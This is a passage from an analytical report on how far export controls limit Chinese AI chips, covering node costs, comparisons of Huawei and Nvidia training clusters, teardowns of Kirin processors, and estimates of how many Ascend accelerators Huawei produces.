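| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives 12, 22, 40 and 71 chips per wafer, so the "chip" is a fixed amount of circuitry that takes up less area at each newer node. It costs 2% more to manufacture at 5nm than at 7nm, so the case for 5nm depends on running costs. If the 5nm chip draws 400 watts, its 7nm equivalent draws about 570 watts on TSMC's figures. Over a year of constant use, the 5nm chip saves 1,500 kilowatt-hours, or $120 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That saving covers its extra $5 manufacturing cost in about two weeks.

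But $120 a year is very little for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The tenfold penalty may hold for chips several generations old, though not for 7nm against 5nm, the comparison that matters for the supposed limits on China.

In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Jones (2020) disputed Khan and Mann's prices. They had written off 25% of a factory's capital cost per year, whereas TSMC spreads equipment costs evenly over five years and building costs over ten. They had also assumed the same profit margin at every node. Jones concluded that their 5nm price was too high, though not by an order of magnitude. Jones sells a competing cost model, but readers can check the point about depreciation against TSMC's accounts. A lower 5nm price would strengthen Khan and Mann's argument, since the newer chip would then be cheaper to make as well as to run.

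*Defying Moore* more recently estimated that a transistor costs 16% less at 5nm than at 7nm, and 19% less at 3nm. These differences are again small, and they assume a foundry with normal equipment. Yield can matter far more. At CSET's 7nm wafer price, a working 665 mm² die costs $228 with 0.1 defects per cm² and $850 with 0.3. A Chinese foundry's extra costs probably come mostly from making 7nm chips without EUV, and only slightly from 7nm being an old node.

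### One training run on two systems

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the best-documented comparison between whole Chinese and American systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips, which TSMC makes on a refined version of its 5nm process. *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) reports speeds in 16-bit arithmetic of about 300 PFLOPS for Huawei's system and 180 PFLOPS for Nvidia's (one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second).

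A training run of 10²⁷ operations would be roughly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. To finish it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a cluster has to complete 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their theoretical speed, the developer has to install about 289,000 PFLOPS.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
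|---|---|---|
| Speed of one system | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| Power of one system | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Systems needed | 965 | 1,608 |
| Chips needed | 370,000 | 116,000 |
| Power needed | 539 MW | 233 MW |

The Huawei cluster needs 3.2 times as many chips and 2.3 times as much power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same power ratio, but the subtitle of Patel and colleagues' article gives 2.6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the fastest AI supercomputer in March 2025, required about 300 MW. It also finds that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year, so a 2.3-fold gap is just under three years of progress.

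The equal 40% is generous to Huawei, whose software is less mature. At 30%, its cluster would need 494,000 chips and 719 MW.

Newer chips make the comparison worse for Huawei. The Ascend 950 performs 1 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI, and a GB200 chip performs about 5. If the developer trains in 8 bits, again at 40% of theoretical speed, the same run takes 289,000 Ascend 950s or 58,000 GB200 chips. Nvidia has also moved on to Rubin, a 3nm generation that it claims delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

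### How much of the gap comes from the node

Since many 910C dies came from TSMC's 7nm lines, the training-run comparison is mostly between two TSMC processes and hardly reflects SMIC's manufacturing problems. TSMC's figures for 5nm explain a factor of 1.43 out of the total 2.3 difference in power. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from the design of the chips and the system around them, including its network. For speed per chip, the density gain of 1.84 and Blackwell's roughly 20% larger silicon area together explain a factor of 2.2 out of 3.2, even assuming that every part of the chip shrinks as well as logic does.

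Nvidia's progress is a useful check, because the company has made large gains without changing node. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and the Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) both use TSMC's 4nm process, which belongs to the 5nm family. Yet a GB200 chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Most of that gain comes from putting two large dies in one package. The GB200 chip draws up to 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so performance per watt rose by a factor of about 1.5. This is as much as TSMC promised for the step from 7nm to 5nm.

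The advertised gain is larger still. The B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.8 times the H100's best figure of 1.98, but the B300's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 8-bit. Halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of two, the second die for another two, and other design changes for the remaining 1.7. Weighted by bit length, as in the American TPP measure, the gain falls to 3.4. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise "Huang's law", a popular estimate of Nvidia's progress, for mixing number formats in this way, which they say nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

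Memory limits how much a chip gains from a better node. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, speed grows about elevenfold in five years and bandwidth slightly less than threefold. More of the arithmetic circuits then sit idle unless the software can reuse data already on the chip.

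*Defying Moore* turns this into a formula. It divides a chip's running time into work limited by arithmetic, work limited by memory bandwidth, and work limited by delays, and then asks how much a new node speeds up each part:

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

The r terms are the shares of running time and the s terms are the speedups of each part. A new node leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, so s_bw is 1. For a move from 12nm to 3nm, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the time and gets 14.5 times faster. Memory takes 26%, and delays take 10% and shrink by a factor of about 2.6:

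1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Arithmetic now accounts for very little of the total time, and memory accounts for most of it. The article estimates that, for large language models, the benefit over a chip held at 7nm is at most 1.3 times from moving to 5nm and at most 1.45 times from moving to 3nm.

Those ceilings look too low. The article gets them by dividing its 12nm results by one another, which implies that a 7nm chip spends only about 37% of its time on arithmetic. Its own measurements of a 7nm A100 training BERT, an early language model, show 73%. With the measured shares in the formula, a 5nm chip is 1.9 times as fast as a 7nm one, or 1.7 times with TSMC's smaller speed gain. One generation therefore probably makes a chip between 1.3 and 1.9 times as fast, depending on how much of the work has to wait for memory.

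The article also claims that good design can make up for an old node. In simulations, a specialised 12nm accelerator of 498 mm² trained a set of standard AI models 2.2 times as fast as the A100, which has a die of over 800 mm². A larger 12nm version was on average 1.1 times as fast as the 5nm-class H100, but slower in training BERT. The simulations were of single chips, and the two designs had 16 and 32 gigabytes of memory, against 40 and 80 for the Nvidia chips, which would be a serious handicap with today's large models. Nvidia could also use the same design ideas at 3nm, so a better design can compensate for an old node only until competitors copy it.

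Huawei's plans depend heavily on improvements other than denser transistors. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, report that Huawei aims for a sevenfold performance gain over two Ascend generations. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20% over that period. The rest of the gain has to come from more silicon per package and from circuits for shorter number formats. Nvidia is making both changes too, on a process about twice as dense.

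Huawei also wants to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking raises density without a finer process, but both layers have to work. Unless the factory tests the dies first and stacks only good ones, a 70% yield on small phone dies means that about half of the two-layer stacks will work. For 800 mm² dies with a 12% yield, between 1% and 2% of the stacks will work, before any losses in bonding.

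Huawei is most competitive on memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar, but the two chips tie on bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more when a trained model generates answers, so a node threshold hampers that work less than it hampers training.

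### Linking more chips

Many people in the Chinese industry think the node gets too much attention. In ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026), SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng argues that what counts is whether the complete system reaches the required performance, but concedes that multi-patterning is slower and more expensive. Huawei has followed this system-level approach with the CloudMatrix 384, which is faster than Nvidia's NVL72 although each of its chips is much slower. It is now moving to "SuperPoDs" of thousands of chips, which its rotating chair Eric Xu presented as one logical machine (Fortune, 2025).

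China can also supply the electricity. The extra 306 MW in the example is about what one Colossus draws. Over 100 days, that is 735 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $59 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the 116,000 Nvidia chips would cost around $4.6 billion at the B300's price. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* warns that countries able to mobilise power and computing quickly could overtake others. The objection is right about electricity, because a 2.3-fold power penalty is unlikely to stop a government that wants the cluster.

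Networking is harder. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system in which each group of eight Ascend chips needs four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The complete system connects 48 of these groups through a second level of switches. The groups are spread over 12 racks, according to *StrataCL* (2026). Patel and colleagues count 14 optical transceivers for each Ascend chip, or nearly 5,400 in all. All of these parts use power and can fail.

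Within the CloudMatrix 384, any chip can reach any other at full speed, though at less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's rack. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot maintain this across 8,192 chips. In the larger system, distant chips share connections that may become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbours. This suits models that consist of many small "experts" and send short messages between them, but other workloads may lose much of the benefit. Nvidia's network also slows sharply outside a rack of 72 chips, but its developers can fit more of the work inside that rack.

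China also has to manufacture the extra chips. The 370,000 Ascend chips in the example contain 740,000 logic dies, which would take about 67,000 wafers at 11 working dies per wafer, or 18,000 at 41. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even at the lower yield, SMIC could therefore make the logic dies in about five weeks if it made nothing else. Epoch AI considers HBM the tighter bottleneck in 2026, and the 7nm limit doesn't apply to the memory factories that make it. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes a shortage among American developers too, but they need fewer chips for the same work.

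Software is the remaining obstacle. Huawei's CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, is harder to use and gets less performance from the hardware. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI concluded that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at a higher cost but will prefer Western ones when they can get them. Huawei would have this software problem even if TSMC made its chips at 3nm. The controls may help to solve it, because developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix the faults in CANN.

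## What teardowns of Chinese chips show

SMIC publishes very little about its best processes, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones and cut up the processors. Their measurements show how far SMIC has got without EUV, and where a Chinese 7nm chip falls short of its competitors.

### How a teardown works

The lab removes the processor from the phone, strips off the memory package on top of it, and photographs the bare silicon. This photograph, called a die shot, shows the chip's layout, so analysts can measure how much a processor core or a cache has shrunk since the previous model. To study the manufacturing process, they cut slices thin enough for an electron microscope, one across the fins and one across the gates, and measure the spacing of each.

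One of Ahmad and Wagner's cuts through Huawei's Kirin 9030 showed rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like a very odd logic circuit. X-ray analysis, which identifies the chemical elements in a slice, revealed that the cut had missed the logic and landed in the memory next to it. The accident was useful because the fins in the processor cores fitted two different patterning methods, and the memory cells pointed to the simpler one. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, from the teardown company TechInsights, extends this reasoning to reconstruct the complete set of masks.

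Microscope images of a chip can't show whether EUV or DUV light printed a line. Ahmad and Wagner distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they don't attribute any layer to EUV or DUV. The main reason to think SMIC works without EUV is that ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

Teardowns can establish what SMIC is able to make, but not its yield, cost or volume. Labs see only chips that worked, and a processor from a factory where 80% of the dies work looks the same as one from a factory where 20% do. The number of masks gives a rough idea of how much work a wafer takes to make, but the cost per chip also depends on the yield. A lab also can't tell from one phone how many more chips the factory could supply.

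### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC calls its three successive 7nm processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1. Huawei's Kirin 9000S, made on N+2, followed in late 2023. TSMC had made Huawei's previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000, on its 5nm process, so Huawei went back a generation when it returned to using its own phone chips. Its next two processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, stayed on N+2.

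The Kirin 9030 arrived in November 2025. Before the first teardowns, Notebookcheck's *Kirin 9030* described it as SMIC's first "5 nm class" phone chip, with about 125 million transistors per square millimetre. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) corrected this in December, reporting that the chip's N+3 process was a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm process and "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5nm class. The earlier TechInsights statement deserves more weight because it is about measured dimensions.

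In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published detailed figures comparing the Kirin 9030 with MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made on N6, the 6nm process in TSMC's 7nm family. The N+2 column below is calculated from the percentage changes they give, and its density figure assumes that SMIC laid out its logic cells the same way on both of its processes.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
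|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Height of a logic cell | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Distance between finest wires | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

TSMC's 5nm process reaches about 138 by the same measure, 22% more than N+3.

The gates on N+3 and N6 are equally far apart, so SMIC's 5% lead in density comes entirely from its shorter cells (240 ÷ 228 = 1.05). SMIC shortened them partly by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which TSMC does not do on N6. But 5% is a small lead for this kind of measurement. In the same teardown, one set of wires on the N6 chip measured 43nm apart instead of the expected 40nm, probably because the wiring was sparse there. SMIC has caught up with N6 on density, but the measurements are too rough to show that it is ahead.

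At 32.5nm, the finest wires on N+3 are closer together than the 36nm wires in Intel's latest laptop chips, which Intel makes on its far more advanced 18A process. But N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A. Intel delivers power from the back of the chip, which leaves so much room on the front that it doesn't need such tight wires. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly claims, based on the wire spacing, that the Kirin has 10% more transistors per square millimetre than the Intel chips.

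Huawei's own density figure for the same chip is 155, in Tingbo He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*. Tingbo He runs Huawei's chip business and uses a simpler formula. Each gate position in a row of cells has room for two transistors, so with Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions:

2 ÷ (57nm × 228nm) ≈ 154 million per mm²

This calculation assumes that every gate position is used, but real circuits leave gaps. A basic two-input logic gate has four transistors and needs a third gate position to separate it from its neighbour, which lowers the figure from 154 to 103. Ahmad and Wagner weight such gates at 60% and a larger storage circuit at 40%, which gives 113. TSMC's N6 would score 146 by Huawei's formula, so comparing Huawei's 155 with TSMC's 108 greatly exaggerates SMIC's lead.

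### Why speed and power lag behind density

The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts. Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work (whole-number calculations) on 1 watt, or 5.4 times as much per watt. That comparison is a bit unfair, because any core wastes power at top speed. Apple's M1, a 2020 chip from TSMC's 5nm lines, is a better match because its large core also draws about 4.5 watts. That core is 57% faster than Huawei's.

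The M1 core does 35% more work per clock cycle, and its higher clock speed accounts for the remaining factor of 1.16. TSMC advertised 15% more speed for 5nm than for 7nm, so the process may explain the higher clock speed and Apple's better design the extra work per cycle. This probably understates the effect of the process, since a core that does more work per cycle needs more transistors, and a denser process fits more of them in the same area.

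The gap is larger against newer chips. Apple's M5 core is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's. The latest graphics processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek are 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as Huawei's, depending on the test. Graphics are the more relevant comparison for AI, because graphics and AI both involve many simple calculations in parallel. Huawei made its biggest gains in graphics. The Kirin 9030's graphics processor is at least 70% faster than its predecessor and, in one test, slightly faster than the one in Apple's A16 from 2022.

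SMIC can buy density with extra printing steps, at the cost in money and yield that multi-patterning brings. Power is harder to buy. The power that a chip uses while computing is

P = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuits that switch in each cycle, C is their capacitance (the charge they need per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Because voltage enters as a square, a process that reaches the same speed at a lower voltage saves a lot of power. Huawei's fastest core needs 1.1 volts. At 0.9 volts and the same speed, it would use a third less.

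N+3's fins are taller and narrower than those on N6, which ought to help, so the shape of SMIC's transistors does not seem to be the problem. But SMIC's finest wires taper toward the bottom and contain a lot of barrier material, leaving less room for copper. Ahmad and Wagner also found only one kind of logic cell in the Kirin, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 customers can also use a three-fin cell, which takes more space but drives more current, for the parts of a chip that have to be fast.

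The Kirin's mid-sized core shows that density can improve while efficiency falls. It is 22% smaller than on N+2 and does 17% more integer work per cycle, but its integer efficiency fell by 7%. It also failed to hold its rated top speed in tests.

### Two dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports that Huawei said it had increased density without a finer process. The chip is the first to use LogicFolding, Huawei's method of splitting a circuit between two dies and bonding them face to face. A signal that would have crossed a long stretch of silicon can instead travel a few micrometres to the other die.

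IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reported die shots of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro that the analysis firm Kurnal Insights released on 30 September. They show two dies of 120.65 mm² each. The hardware channel Geekerwan had a lab slice the chip open, and Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an upper die on N+3 for computing and a lower die on the older N+2 for cache and external connections. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

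Huawei's figures for the vertical connections fit these measurements well. Tingbo He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, gives a spacing of 1.5 micrometres and a total of 50 million connections. A grid with that spacing on a die of 120.65 mm² has room for 54 million.

It is less clear how much logic Huawei has stacked. Downing (2026) notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache and external connections. Bùi writes that each major block spans both dies, but his example is a core with most of its arithmetic circuits on top and its caches underneath. AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei's connections are much denser than AMD's, and it calls this first version "deliberately conservative", so the chip is probably somewhere between AMD's approach and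 the full folding that Huawei describes.

Transistor density rose from 155 to 238 by Huawei's formula, but the formula divides the transistors in both stacked dies by the area of one. The average density per layer is 119, lower than that of the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro. The new chip also uses 241 mm² of silicon, compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030.

The extra silicon does seem to buy efficiency. Tingbo He reports that, at the same performance as the Kirin 9030 Pro, the main processor core uses 41% less power and the AI unit 66% less. These are Huawei's own tests, but the power formula offers a partial check. The processor core now runs at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1, with a 9% lower clock:

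(0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × 0.91 ≈ 0.61

That saves 39%, nearly all of the 41%. In the AI unit, the voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and the clock by 63%, which alone would save about 85%. The actual saving is smaller because four large cores replace one large and two small ones. Huawei is spreading the work over more silicon and running that silicon slowly. This should work for AI accelerators too, but it uses more wafers for the same computing speed.

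The bonding method may waste some good dies, because Huawei joins whole wafers before cutting them up and so cannot pick out the good dies first. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University told TechSoda that the machines for bonding individual dies are under strict American, Dutch and Japanese export controls, while wafer bonders from the Austrian company EVG are easier to get. Huawei has put the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones. A commentator quoted by IT之家 suspects this is because packaging yield is low, though the company could be reserving its best chip for those phones.

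### Possible next steps without EUV

Ahmad and Wagner sketch two further, hypothetical SMIC processes. N+4 would put the gates 54nm apart and reduce the cell height to 198nm, for a density of about 138 million transistors per mm², equal to TSMC's 5nm process. SMIC would have to narrow the cells' wiring and probably use quadruple patterning on two more metal layers. Ahmad and Wagner consider each of these changes plausible on its own but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would reach about 164 million transistors per mm² by moving power wiring and some contacts to the back of the chip, which requires several new manufacturing steps.

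Huawei's plans rely more on stacking. Tingbo He writes that the company already has working silicon for the 2027 Kirin, with more than 100 million vertical connections. Its fastest core is supposed to run at 3.39 GHz, up from 3.1 GHz this year, and Huawei wants 4 GHz by 2029. The 2028 and 2029 versions exist only as designs. By 2035, Huawei hopes to reach a density of 400 or more with three or more layers.

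Adding layers may help less than their number suggests. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) compared circuits with four tiers of transistors against circuits with two. With four tiers, the cells were 40% shorter, but after wiring, the circuit was only 12.8% smaller and ran 10.9% slower, because the vertical connections added resistance and crowded out other wires. Bonding finished dies is a different technique, but Huawei would also have to route signals through every added layer.

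Huawei's competitors can stack dies too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks a 2nm die on a 3nm one, would score 460 in 2026 if AMD counted both layers as Huawei does. They put Huawei's target for 2031 at 295.

### How well the 7nm limit has held

SMIC has moved past ordinary 7nm and is now about halfway to 5nm. Its N+3 process is 22% denser than N+2, and TSMC's 5nm is 22% denser than N+3. The Kirin 9000S, made on N+2, and the Kirin 9030, made on N+3, came out a little over two years apart, so SMIC took that long to advance half a generation. TSMC went all the way from 7nm to 5nm in about two years.

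Tingbo He says that shrinking beyond 7nm requires EUV, which Huawei cannot get. Huawei has an interest in saying so because it is promoting LogicFolding as the alternative. SMIC was also still able to shrink a little further with N+3. But Huawei would have much less reason to bond two dies together in a phone if it could get good 5nm chips from a domestic foundry.

Chinese chips have slightly exceeded 7nm density and may exceed it further. The lack of EUV has limited speed per watt more than density, although part of the gap in speed per watt comes from Huawei's designs. The Kirin 9030 is weaker evidence for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI accelerators need much larger dies, which are far more likely to contain a defect.

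## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

Analysts estimate China's output of AI chips from factory capacity, memory supplies and sales, because teardowns don't show how many chips were made. The most detailed estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, which together would have roughly 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. The shortage of HBM probably limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's 7nm process does.

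### How to estimate output from outside

For the processor, analysts multiply four numbers:

working dies = wafers × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield

Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 each need two logic dies, and some chips fail during packaging, when the factory joins the dies to the memory. Halving the number of working dies and multiplying by the packaging yield gives the number of chips that the logic supply allows. A similar calculation gives the number that the memory supply allows, and the lower number is the possible output.

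Only the number of dies per wafer is well established, at about 80 for the 910C and 143 for the 950. The number of wafers is much less certain. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7nm and below to be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called that estimate conservative. But Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase capacity fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of only about 20,000.

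The share of wafers that goes to AI chips is a guess, because SMIC also makes phone processors, which are more profitable while yields on large dies are poor. The yield is mostly a guess too. Tom's Hardware reports that about 20% of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, meet the specification, but that figure may not apply to Huawei, whose dies differ in size and design. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the chips survive packaging.

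These estimates are easy to get wrong. SemiAnalysis writes that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month. At 80 dies per wafer, that many wafers would yield at most 1.6 million dies, even if every die worked. The claim makes sense if the figure is per year.

### Epoch AI's study of Huawei

Epoch AI's September 2026 study bases its estimates on memory instead of wafers. It calculates how many Ascend chips Huawei could equip from each source of memory, then converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing their 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so the study compares its 16-bit speed.

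The chip counts below are the study's median estimates for 2026. The last column is calculated from the chips' speeds, about 0.5 H100-equivalents for a 950 and 0.79 for a 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
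| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so it produces about 26 times as much computing power, which Somala and Bye round to 25. Huawei's share is just under 4%, and reaches only 6% at the extremes of the study's confidence intervals.

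Comparing the flagship chips gives nearly the same ratio. In 4-bit arithmetic, Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS and Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5. These are speeds on paper, and the real gap is probably wider. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the 910C has 79% of the H100's speed on paper, but that DeepSeek's researchers put its real performance at 60% of the H100's.

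Some of the chip counts rest on weak evidence. The 750,000 950PRs come from a press report about Huawei's plans. For the stockpile, Epoch AI starts from 13 million foreign HBM stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them. It then subtracts the memory in the 300,000 910Bs (an older Ascend with four stacks) and 610,000 910Cs (eight stacks) that Huawei had already built, allowing for packaging losses:

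13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks received

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks used

(10.4 − 7.6) million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs

If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips, or 410,000 if it had received 90%. The other 150,000 910Cs in the estimate depend on smuggling in 2025. The study estimates smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung chips. It treats the excess revenue as smuggled HBM and converts it into gigabytes at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI itself calls this "highly speculative".

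Timing matters even more for Chinese HBM. Epoch AI treats forecasts of memory capacity as levels reached at the end of each year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Without those two assumptions, its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM would be nearly a million instead of 240,000. Both assumptions are reasonable for a production line that is still growing, and even a million 950DTs would add only about 0.4 million H100-equivalents to Huawei's total.

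### The projection to 2030 and 2031

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. It attributes the gap to Nvidia's larger supply of usable HBM and the greater computing power Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
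| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where its output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The 2030 estimate is rough because it depends on the assumed speed and memory of a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications.

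The study gives no production estimate for 2031. It discusses Huawei's target of using LogicFolding to match the density of a 1.4nm process that year, and forecasts that Nvidia will stack denser layers as early as 2028. It also forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024.

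### A near-tie in units

IDC, a market research firm, counts shipments instead of modelling production. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises an IDC report seen by Reuters. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

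These figures are compatible with a 25-fold gap in computing power. IDC counts only Nvidia's sales in China. If Nvidia makes half of its 5.9 million chips in each half of the year, those sales were less than a quarter of its worldwide output in that half. IDC also counts every accelerator as one unit, whatever its speed.

Even inside China, the unit counts are not enough to tell which company supplied more computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the B200 and B300. At the average speed in Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia's chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all slowed-down H20s, and about 680,000 if they were all H200s.

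By IDC's count, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 chips in the second half of the year, 62% more than in the first, to reach the forecast of 1.5 million. That is possible, since the 950PR only entered mass production early in the year and the 950DT was due in the fourth quarter, but it is a steep increase. At the first half's pace, Huawei would ship 1.14 million chips in the year and have about 3% of Nvidia's computing power instead of 4%.

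### Why the estimates differ

In November 2025, Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told a congressional hearing that China still could not make logic chips better than 7nm at scale. In his testimony, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), he gave no count of Huawei's Ascend chips, saying only that China is "likely producing some 7nm AI chips domestically". In a December article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave a median scenario of 1 million Huawei chips in 2026 and a high scenario of 2 million.

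The estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of about twenty:

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | Only Chinese HBM |
| McGuire, median, December 2025 | 1 million | Growth from 400,000 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.5 million | Half the chips use slower memory |
| McGuire, high, December 2025 | 2 million | Growth from 800,000 in 2025 |
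| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Over 5 million | Enough HBM for every logic die |

The lowest and highest figures come from the same article and use the same forecast for SMIC, differing only in their assumptions about memory. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI's figure for Ascends with Chinese HBM is almost the same, at 240,000. Epoch's total is much higher because it also counts chips that use leftover foreign HBM and, above all, the 950PR. Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

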